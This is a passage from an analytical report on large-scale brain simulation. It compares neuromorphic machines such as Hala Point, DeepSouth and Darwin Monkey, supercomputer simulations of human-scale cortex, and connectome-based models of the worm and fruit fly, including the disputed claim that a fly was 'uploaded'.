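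These forecasts were much more accurate than those of de Garis or Markram, but they were much easier to meet. For Pohoiki Springs, Intel had already designed the chip and needed only to connect 768 copies. Hala Point required a new chip with more than seven times as many neurons, which is ordinary work for a company that designs processors. Intel did not have to measure any brain tissue or decide what a billion neurons should do.

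Hala Point has only about 111 synapses per neuron. A network with 1,000 synapses per neuron would use all of the machine's synapses at 128 million neurons, and one wired as densely as the Potjans–Diesmann model would do so at about 33 million. Intel compared the machine's capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, which is fair only for the number of neurons.

### DeepSouth and Darwin Monkey

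In December 2023 André van Schaik announced DeepSouth, a machine for Western Sydney University. The university's *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer* describes it as the first supercomputer able to simulate networks at the scale of the human brain, with 228 trillion synaptic operations a second. It uses off-the-shelf chips whose circuits the user can rearrange (The Decoder, *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024*). It was due to arrive in April 2024 (Data Center Dynamics, *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024*).

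DeepSouth's headline figure of 228 trillion operations a second is a processing rate, and the size of brain it corresponds to depends on the firing rate. With 10¹⁴ synapses, it allows each synapse to receive about 2.3 spikes a second. The earlier estimate for a human-sized network used an average of 10 hertz, which would require about four times DeepSouth's capacity. IBM's Sequoia run had already passed 10¹⁴ synapses, though far slower than real time, so DeepSouth could be the first only among simulations that run at or near real time. The announcements give a specification and a planned date, but the machine would need a measured run at that scale to count as a success.

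Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025. According to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), it has 960 Darwin 3 chips, more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes this as roughly on par with a macaque. The resemblance is weak in synapses, because Darwin Monkey has only about 50 per neuron. Even at 1,000 per neuron, a brain of that size would have 20 times as many.

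| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, as designed | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | Up to 90 kW |
| SpiNNaker, at the density of the 2019 run | 11 million | 43 billion | 3,900 | – |
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | Up to 2.6 kW |
| Darwin Monkey (2025) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | About 2 kW |

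Darwin Monkey has nearly twice as many neurons as Hala Point but may have fewer synapses. Ranking machines by neuron count therefore favours those with fewer synapses per neuron.

Its developers made claims about its abilities as well as its size. They told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that it was the first brain-like computer to combine advanced thinking with vision, hearing, language and learning. They hope it will be a step towards human-like AI. Researchers could test the claims about its abilities by comparing it with ordinary AI systems on the same tasks.

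### Where the chips save energy

Neuromorphic chips have done best on tasks where small amounts of data arrive continuously and need an immediate answer. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many inputs together, but waiting to collect them delays the first result. Loihi, which is event-driven like TrueNorth, can handle one input at a time without wasting much energy.

Chris Eliasmith, who designed the Spaun brain model and runs a company that works with Intel, reported that Loihi used 109 times less power than a GPU on a real-time deep-learning benchmark. It used only five times less power than hardware made for small connected devices. The second comparison is more useful, since few designers would put a large GPU in a battery-powered sensor. But when Eliasmith's team made the network 50 times larger, Loihi needed 30 percent more power and still ran in real time, while the small-device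 hardware needed 500 percent more and could not keep up.

Konstantinos Michmizos of Rutgers University used Loihi to help a robot map its surroundings while working out its own position. The chip was as accurate as a widely used method on an ordinary processor, with a hundredth of the energy use. The largest reported saving is for constraint satisfaction problems such as sudoku and airline scheduling. Intel found that Pohoiki Springs could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as the best ordinary processors on these problems. All of these results came from Intel or its research partners, and the 10,000-fold figure is for the most favourable case.

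Intel also tested Hala Point on a conventional neural network, where it achieved 15 trillion operations per second per watt, which Intel described as rivalling or exceeding GPUs and ordinary processors. But the test network received random noise as input and had no task. It had about 30 million neurons, under three percent of the machine's capacity. Intel had removed nine-tenths of the network's connections, and only about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. The result is good evidence of what the hardware can do with a suitable network, but most large AI models are much less sparse.

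The energy results for brain simulation are mixed. Rhodes and colleagues measured 0.63 microjoules on SpiNNaker for each spike that reached a synapse, about a ninth of what the conventional high-performance computer had needed. GPUs needed between 0.3 and 2 microjoules, so SpiNNaker was no better than a good GPU, though it used a much older manufacturing process and most of its energy went on keeping the machine switched on. Even so, it drew about 590 watts to simulate one square millimetre of cortex, whereas the entire human cortex uses about 12 watts.

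### Efficiency as the aim

The designers can reply that brain size is the wrong standard because they were trying to make computers more efficient. Intel's statements support this. In 2020 it called its neuromorphic systems research tools that were "not intended to replace conventional computing systems", and in 2024 it wrote that Hala Point was "not intended for neuroscience modeling". Sandia planned to use the machine for problems in physics and computing. For that work, 111 synapses per neuron is a defect only if the networks Sandia wants to run need more.

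Intel nevertheless put the neuron count in its headlines and compared its machines to the brains of small mammals, owls and monkeys. In 2024 it made the comparison in the same sentence as the disclaimer that Hala Point was not meant to simulate a brain. Its 2020 comparison of Pohoiki Springs with a small mammal's brain had no such disclaimer.

The reply works less well for SpiNNaker. Its designers wanted to find principles for energy-efficient computing, but they also stated that they aimed to build a platform on which neuroscientists could simulate large networks in real time, and their flagship goal was a billion neurons. In 2010 Furber said that his group had concentrated on chip design and had not yet contributed anything to the study of neural networks. He wanted real-time speed so that researchers could connect simulated brains to robots, and by 2018 a SpiNNaker system was steering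 a small robot towards some objects while ignoring others.

Setting a neuron-count target is a poor way to pursue efficiency. Some of Intel's most practical demonstrations needed very few neurons. Loihi chips have recognised gestures, read braille through artificial skin and learned new smells on tens of milliwatts. Intel's smallest system for such work has two chips and 262,000 neurons.

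## Supercomputer simulations with as many neurons as a whole cortex

Researchers can simulate a brain-sized network without special hardware. A general-purpose supercomputer can run almost any neuron model, and its users can simulate a larger network if they accept a lower speed. One researcher made this trade in 2005 and simulated more neurons than a human brain has, 18 years before Markram's date for a complete human brain.

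### A hundred billion neurons on 27 processors

On 27 October 2005, Eugene Izhikevich finished running a simulation of 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses. His website statement, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes the network as a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square with parts of the thalamus. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from living brains. Simulating one second took 50 days on 27 ordinary processors, 4.3 million times slower than real time.

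At one byte each, the synapses would have filled a petabyte of memory, or 37 terabytes per processor. No such cluster had that much in 2005, so Izhikevich must have recomputed each neuron's connections whenever he needed them. That works only if the synapses never change. Consistent with this, Acamedia's *Large brain simulations* describes the network as a simpler version of an existing model, with the same anatomy but no plasticity. The anatomy came from studies of the cat's visual cortex.

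*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* describes a related model with only a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. But its neurons have several compartments each and reproduce responses recorded from rat cells, so it can be checked against biology in more ways than the giant network can.

Twenty-seven 3-gigahertz processors go through about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in 50 days. An exaflop machine performs more operations than that in one second. If arithmetic were the only limit, today's largest computers could run Izhikevich's network in roughly real time.

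### Memory and messages

In 2013 a team led by Markus Diesmann simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors of the K computer in Kobe. RIKEN (2013), the research institute that operated the machine, reported that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. The network was a benchmark for NEST, the free program the team used, which simulates networks of point neurons.

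OIST, another Japanese institute involved, called this the largest general neuronal network simulation to date, with 16 percent more synapses than the previous record. That margin is consistent with the previous record being IBM's cat-scale run of 2009. IBM's 2012 run had far more neurons and synapses, but its one-bit synapses were much simpler than those of a general simulator.

Diesmann told R&D World that a network with about one percent of the human brain's neurons filled the entire main memory of machines like K. The synapses take up much of that memory, but the index needed to find them can also be very large. When a spike arrives, a processor must look up which of its own neurons the spike affects. The simplest index has an entry for every neuron in the network, including those with no connections to that processor. With 86 billion neurons and eight bytes per entry, the index takes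 688 gigabytes. Every process needs its own copy, so adding more computers does not make the copies smaller.

*A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) measured this kind of growth by increasing both the network and the number of computers tenfold, so that each computer had about the same number of neurons and synapses to update. Memory use per process still rose, and the time to simulate a tenth of a second increased from 237 to 667 seconds. The largest network had 860 million neurons and ran about 6,700 times slower than real time. According to the paper, adding machines would not be enough to reach 86 billion neurons.

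The other bottleneck is the number of tiny messages, which SpiNNaker's designers addressed with a special network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. On average, each process exchanged spikes with about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. Messages that small would use only about four percent of a network link's capacity.

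The simulation sustained 24.4 petaflops on processors with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaflops. It used around one percent of their peak capacity, so faster processors alone would have helped little.

### How the software changed

One remedy is to keep connected neurons close together in the computer. Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019), in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, divided a sheet of about six billion neurons into tiles and spread the tiles across processors. Most connections in the cortex are short, so most spikes stay within a tile or cross into a neighbouring one.

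The same three researchers then simulated a human-scale cerebellum. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model of 68 billion spiking neurons arranged in layered sheets, 39 times as many neurons as Diesmann's team had simulated on the same machine. The cerebellum is easier to simulate at this scale because most of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have only a few inputs each.

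NEST's developers changed the program to send spikes only to the processes that needed them, rather than to every process. Feng and colleagues went further by using the delays in real nerve fibres. A spike due to reach its target many time steps later need not be sent immediately, so the program can bundle it with others going the same way and send them while the processors are computing. On LineShine, the whole application ran 59 to 262 percent faster with this method than with standard communication routines.

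Feng and colleagues removed index entries for neurons with no local targets, which cut memory use in a test to 65 percent of the original. Then, instead of storing synapses, they regenerated them each time a neuron fired, using the same random-number seed to reproduce the same targets, strengths and delays. This cut memory use to 22 percent. Like Izhikevich's network, a network built this way cannot learn, because a regenerated synapse always returns to its original strength.

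### Fudan's model of one person's brain

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have developed a human-scale model under two names, Digital Brain and *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model based on MRI scans of its senior author, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks, or voxels, and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used scans of water movement along nerve fibres to estimate the probability that any two voxels connect.

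An average voxel holds 3.6 million neurons, so the scans can't show which individual cells connect. The program chose those connections at random, and for voxels in the cortex it used a circuit diagram based on the cat's visual cortex. The model is therefore specific to the scanned person only at the level of regions and voxels.

The full network has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and a reported 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs and was 65 times slower than real time at an average firing rate of 7 hertz and 119 times slower at 30 hertz. The team reduced traffic between GPUs by placing strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and sending messages between groups of GPUs through a few bridges.

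The synapse count may be too high by a factor of two. Lu and colleagues give averages of 1,000 inputs per neuron in most of the brain and 100 in the cerebellum, which imply a total of 23.9 trillion, half the number reported. They may have counted each connection twice, once for each of two receptor types it acts through. Four fifths of the model's neurons are in the cerebellum, and these take little computation to simulate because each has few synapses.

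In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the work, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimated that the model had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's computing rate. They concluded that the largest computers could almost model every synapse. The LineShine run soon supported this conclusion, at least for a brain of 100 trillion synapses, but Wang and Aimone put the human total at a quadrillion, ten times as many.

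They also expected realism to become harder to achieve than size. Learning, branching neurons and the randomness of real synapses could all raise the computing power needed far beyond what present machines can supply. Speed matters too, because many changes in the brain take weeks or months. At Fudan's best speed, simulating one month would take more than five years.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

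In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners, including Tadashi Yamazaki from the cerebellum project, presented a simulation of a mouse cortex with detailed neurons. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the model has more than twice as many neurons as Blue Brain's largest detailed model and covers 86 connected regions. GeekWire reports that the team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. Unlike the human-scale models, this one draws on cell-level measurements from the species it simulates.

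*Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the mouse cortex simulation took 32 seconds of computing for each simulated second. That is closer to real time than Fudan's model, but the simulation had about 9,000 times fewer neurons and ran on Japan's largest supercomputer.

Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.3 petaflops for the mouse simulation. If that rate applies to the run with a slowdown of 32, simulating a human brain with such neurons in real time would require around 2,200 exaflops of sustained performance. This is about 20 times the earlier estimate based on Markram's rat model. The two models use different equations and time steps, so the gap mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are.

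### JUPITER and the human cortex

Diesmann's laboratory at Jülich is next to the exascale computer JUPITER. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, rewrote the GPU version of NEST for machines of this kind. Each GPU now builds its own part of the network, whereas previously ordinary processors built the network and copied it to the GPUs. Two GPUs that share connections start from the same random seed, so they produce matching lists of neurons without exchanging messages. For a model of the macaque's visual cortex with 4 million neurons, the new version reduced construction time from 686 seconds to 56. Once built, the model ran about 15 times slower than real time.

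The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, connected at random, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger sizes, the researchers used a dry run, in which four processes each built their share of the network and the rest was not built. This tests memory use and construction time but simulates no activity, so it cannot measure how fast the complete network would run.

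From these results, Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human cortex. That allows 5,000 synapses per neuron, fewer than half the 11,250 in the network they tested. The projection is a well-supported estimate of what would fit, but in 2026 Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported it as a network the team had demonstrated on JUPITER.

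| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1 quadrillion | Simplified spiking | Cat visual cortex | 4.3 million |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | Benchmark network | 2,400 |
| Cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | – | Spiking | Layered cerebellar circuit | – |
| Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | One person's MRI and cat cortex | 65–119 |
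| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed | Mouse atlases | 32 |
| Golosio and colleagues, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | Random | – |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | MRI | – |

### Forecasting the measurements as well

In 2019 Igarashi and colleagues expected supercomputers to reach an exaflop in the 2020s and to make possible a human-scale model "with realistic anatomical and physiological parameters". Supercomputers reached an exaflop in 2022, and the Fudan and LineShine simulations have since reached human-scale neuron counts, but the models still lack realistic parameters. Feng and colleagues, for example, left plasticity out of their model because they judged that there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

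A forecast for a realistic model therefore has to extrapolate progress in measurement too. Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025) takes this wider approach by considering technological trends in related fields. The forecast depends heavily on which measurements a model needs. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but researchers also need recordings of the neurons' activity to check a simulation.

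Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse brain at once. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. They conclude that researchers will have to learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. That depends on a scientific discovery, so forecasters cannot predict when it will happen from trends in recording speed.

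Neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of* gave much later dates than a hardware forecast would. Their median estimate for the first whole-brain emulation was about 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They gave a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90 percent chance by 2200. The Allen Institute is more optimistic. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, writes that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

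### What the models can do

The cerebellum model comes closest to performing a known function of the part of the brain it represents. Yamaura and colleagues tested it on the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and it reproduced neural activity patterns seen in animals. They call the task a benchmark and do not claim that the model does everything a cerebellum does.

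Fudan's model matched brain scans and took part in a visual task, but both results need careful interpretation. The researchers first fitted a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, to scans of a resting brain, repeatedly adjusting its synapse strengths until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed the real ones with an average correlation of 0.93. This shows that they can make the model follow a scan, but it is weaker evidence that the model's circuits produce the signals the way the brain does.

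In the visual task, a person rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The researchers calculated input currents that made the model's primary visual area reproduce the person's measured response, then let activity spread through the rest of the network, so the model never received the pictures themselves. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.98 with the real scan in the visual area, where they had fitted it, and 0.53 on average across the brain. They then trained a formula on the person's real brain activity and used it to predict the ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Some of the information about the ratings may already have been in the person's visual response. Predicting the ratings from that response alone would show how much the simulated brain added.

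Lu and colleagues claim that the model shows a digital representation of the human brain is feasible, but they acknowledge that matching scans is a limited test of its scientific value. Feng and colleagues go further, claiming that CerebroSim makes human-brain models practical for studying disorders such as epilepsy. Their biological evidence is a comparison of simulated spikes from 5,638 of 86 billion neurons under normal and epileptic conditions. The epileptic network fired less regularly, but they did not compare these spikes with recordings from patients.

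The simulated mouse cortex has so far performed no task and has produced activity like that of a resting brain. Its makers hope to use it to watch how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, called the simulation "a technical milestone" that gave his team confidence in building larger models.

Diesmann makes a more general case for size, telling New Scientist, as Futurism reports, that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". One good biological reason to build larger models is that about half the inputs to a cortical neuron come from outside its local circuit, and a small model has to replace them with artificial signals. A larger model can include the neurons that send these inputs, but it also needs accurate data on how the distant regions connect. Thomas Nowotny, who develops brain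 simulation software at the University of Sussex, cautioned that "we can't actually build brains".

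## The worm and the fly: simulating brains whose wiring is known

Nobody has mapped a human brain cell by cell, so human-scale simulations use brain scans and cat anatomy to guess which neurons connect. For two much smaller animals, biologists have published actual wiring diagrams, of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Both animals have few enough neurons to simulate on a home computer. Yet nobody has finished copying the worm's brain, which suggests that neuron count and computing power are not the main obstacles.

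### OpenWorm after fifteen years

The worm has 302 neurons. Even if each had 1,000 compartments and required 1.2 million FLOP per millisecond, simulating the whole nervous system would take only about 0.36 teraflops, which an ordinary laptop with a graphics chip can supply. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that consumer hardware is easily enough to simulate the worm.

Drawing the 1986 diagram took 15 years. The biologists' computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task, so they traced neurons through printed electron microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly from one cell to another.

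On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons, according to Asterisk. Early the next year he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, assembled a team for OpenWorm, an open-source project that depends on volunteers. *The OpenWorm Project* gives two long-term goals for the simulated worm. Its behavior should be statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms, and it should be a faithful biological model of the animal.

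The project is far from both. Its February 2026 roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) describes a working simulation of 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, which move a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. The neurons' four types of ion channel come from studies of muscle. Signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense touch.

The standard run lasts 15 milliseconds. According to the roadmap, the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's. But a crawling worm typically takes more than a second to complete one wave, so the frequency must have been measured in longer runs. The software that makes the videos runs out of memory after two seconds, and the tool for comparing the simulated movement with real worms is broken.

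OpenWorm planned to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September 2026 and to add touch and slow chemical signals by December. Its eventual target is all 959 cells of the adult body. The roadmap lists most of the early tasks with the person in charge still to be decided.

In 2024, another group produced a better-integrated model, BAAIWorm, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as having 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel and a body that sends information back to the brain. It moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. The group checked five neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and performs one behaviour.

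OpenWorm's progress has been slow partly for organisational reasons. Broken software and a shortage of staff delayed the project, and Larson has called for a dedicated institute like the Allen Institute. But more money would not have been enough in 2011, because the tools for recording and stimulating the worm's neurons were still immature.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram shows where one neuron contacts another, but not whether a signal there raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, or by how much. Most of the worm's neurons also appear to send graded signals instead of spikes, so a modeller needs to know how each neuron's output varies with its voltage. OpenWorm plans to estimate these properties from gene activity, with estimates calibrated on about 20 neurons with known electrical properties.

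Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much this variation matters to a simulation. It could make combining data from different worms misleading, or mean that many individual connections are unimportant.

Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can travel beyond the synapse and affect distant cells for seconds or hours. Researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptide signaling. No simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey includes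 neuropeptides.

Modellers need recordings of neural activity to fit the missing values and to test the model. One of the best datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, with fewer than two measurements a second. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict upcoming activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict activity without explaining how the worm's cells produce it.

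### A fly model built from a wiring diagram

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its behaviour is much richer. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the brain of one female fly. The map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to FlyWire, the project that produced it. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and correcting its errors took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

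Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants. The strength of a connection follows a simple rule:

strength = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

To set the sign, the team used a program that predicts from the microscope images which transmitter each synapse releases. If more than half of a neuron's output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the whole neuron as inhibitory and gave it a sign of −1. They treated all other neurons as excitatory and gave them a sign of +1.

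The 0.275 millivolts is the only value they adjusted. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. With the model's time constants, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons therefore fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

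Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 networks, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring.

The team also tested the model's predictions in living flies, mainly by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, four lifted the proboscis.

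Across all the experiments, 91 percent of 164 predictions held. That figure overstates the model's skill, because 92 of the 106 types do not move the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 percent of them. The model was right on 84 percent of the other 58 predictions.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and real flies behaved that way. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. Comparing the synapse counts alone would not have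 revealed such a large difference.

The errors point to information missing from the map. One neuron, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding in real flies but had little effect in the model, probably because it acts through neuropeptides, which the map does not show. The model also handles some inhibitory neurons badly because its neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. Whether each connection excites or inhibits is also uncertain, since glutamate can excite some fly neurons. When the team made all glutamate neurons in the model excitatory, bitter tastes and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding.

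Computing power was a minor problem. Simulating one second of activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread. In September 2026 a hobbyist ran a simulation based on a newer map of 166,700 neurons at 1.46 times real time on a consumer graphics card (boat.horse, *Fly Rig Anatomy*, 2026).

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also said the earlier brain model was 95 percent accurate, but that figure matches only the test of 106 neuron types.

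Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing physics model of a fly's body. Philip Shiu works for Eon. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It simulates the brain for 15 milliseconds, reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs.

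The brain model therefore chooses among a few behaviours but does not produce the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord produce them, and the simulation includes none of these neurons. Eon set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It also ran a model of the visual system but called the model's activity "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

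Neuroscientists objected that the video was poor evidence for an upload. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers can turn badly timed signals into normal steps, which hides errors in the brain model. The foundation wants tests that compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly.

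Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The fly walked, so realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. In *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, researchers at Janelia had already made a virtual fly walk and fly using a trained network and no wiring diagram.

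The paper's reviewers agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment. Brunton's team said that a randomly connected network would work equally well, but did not test one. Walking and a worm's crawling are both rhythmic, so the worm's neurons may have supplied a useful rhythm. The experiment also differs from Eon's method, in which people set the link between brain and body by hand.

Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might make Eon's fly walk. He is probably right, but feeding depends more on the wiring. Shuffling the connections in Shiu and colleagues' model almost always stopped the sugar signal from reaching MN9. Eon could measure how much the fly's wiring contributes by repeating that test with the body attached.

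Eon conceded much of the criticism. It wrote in its technical account that the result did not prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Andregg defended calling it an upload, saying that uploading has different levels. Preserving Hope replied that by this standard Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

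Andregg also explained that Eon could not trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned its body. Scientists partly removed this obstacle in September 2026 by releasing the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes it as the first such map for an adult male animal. Hobbyists soon connected the map to video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full path from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on one song and barely used its vision.

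### Spaun: eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published Spaun in 2012. The group decided what each part of the model should compute and then calculated connection strengths that would make spiking neurons compute it, rather than copying a wiring diagram and observing what the network did. The parts correspond to regions of the human brain, and a model of the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, selects Spaun's next action.

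Spaun takes images of digits and symbols as input and answers by writing with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks: copying a digit's style, recognising digits, learning which of several choices brings the most reward, recalling a list, counting, answering questions about a list, applying a pattern to new symbols, and completing a sequence like those in intelligence tests. It switches between tasks without any change to the program. It recalls the first and last items of a list most accurately, as people do.

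IBM's cat-scale simulation had 640 times as many neurons as Spaun, and its Sequoia simulation had about 212,000 times as many, but neither performed a task. Spaun's design prevented it from learning an entirely new task. Its success at other tasks is only weak evidence about how real brains work, because a different set of connections could produce the same answers.

### Which input is missing for each animal

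Zanichelli and colleagues' survey shows how the shortages of wiring, recordings and computing power change with the size of the animal.

| Animal | Wiring | Activity recorded at single-cell resolution | Computer for simple neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About ten complete maps, with gaps in the electrical links | About half of the neurons at once | Consumer hardware |
| Fly | Complete maps of the brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons, too slowly to catch every spike | One GPU |
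| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1 percent | About 0.1 petaflops and 1–2 terabytes of memory |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Very small areas, in patients | One of the largest supercomputers |

Simulations of the worm and the fly mainly lack data on what the connections do. Recording more spontaneous activity will only partly solve this, because many different sets of connection strengths can produce the same activity. Researchers also need to stimulate neurons one by one and measure the effects. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

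A wiring map is also missing for the mouse. A single modern GPU is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain with simple neurons, but its memory is at most 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need several. Mapping the brain is much harder. The images alone would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are larger and harder to trace. At the same price, a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion to reconstruct, and memory and communication between processors would also limit the simulation.

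Mapping can become cheaper because dead tissue can stay under a microscope for years, whereas recording requires a living brain. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict any animal's neural activity from its brain's structure. To learn how to do this for mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, flies and young zebrafish, and collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individuals.

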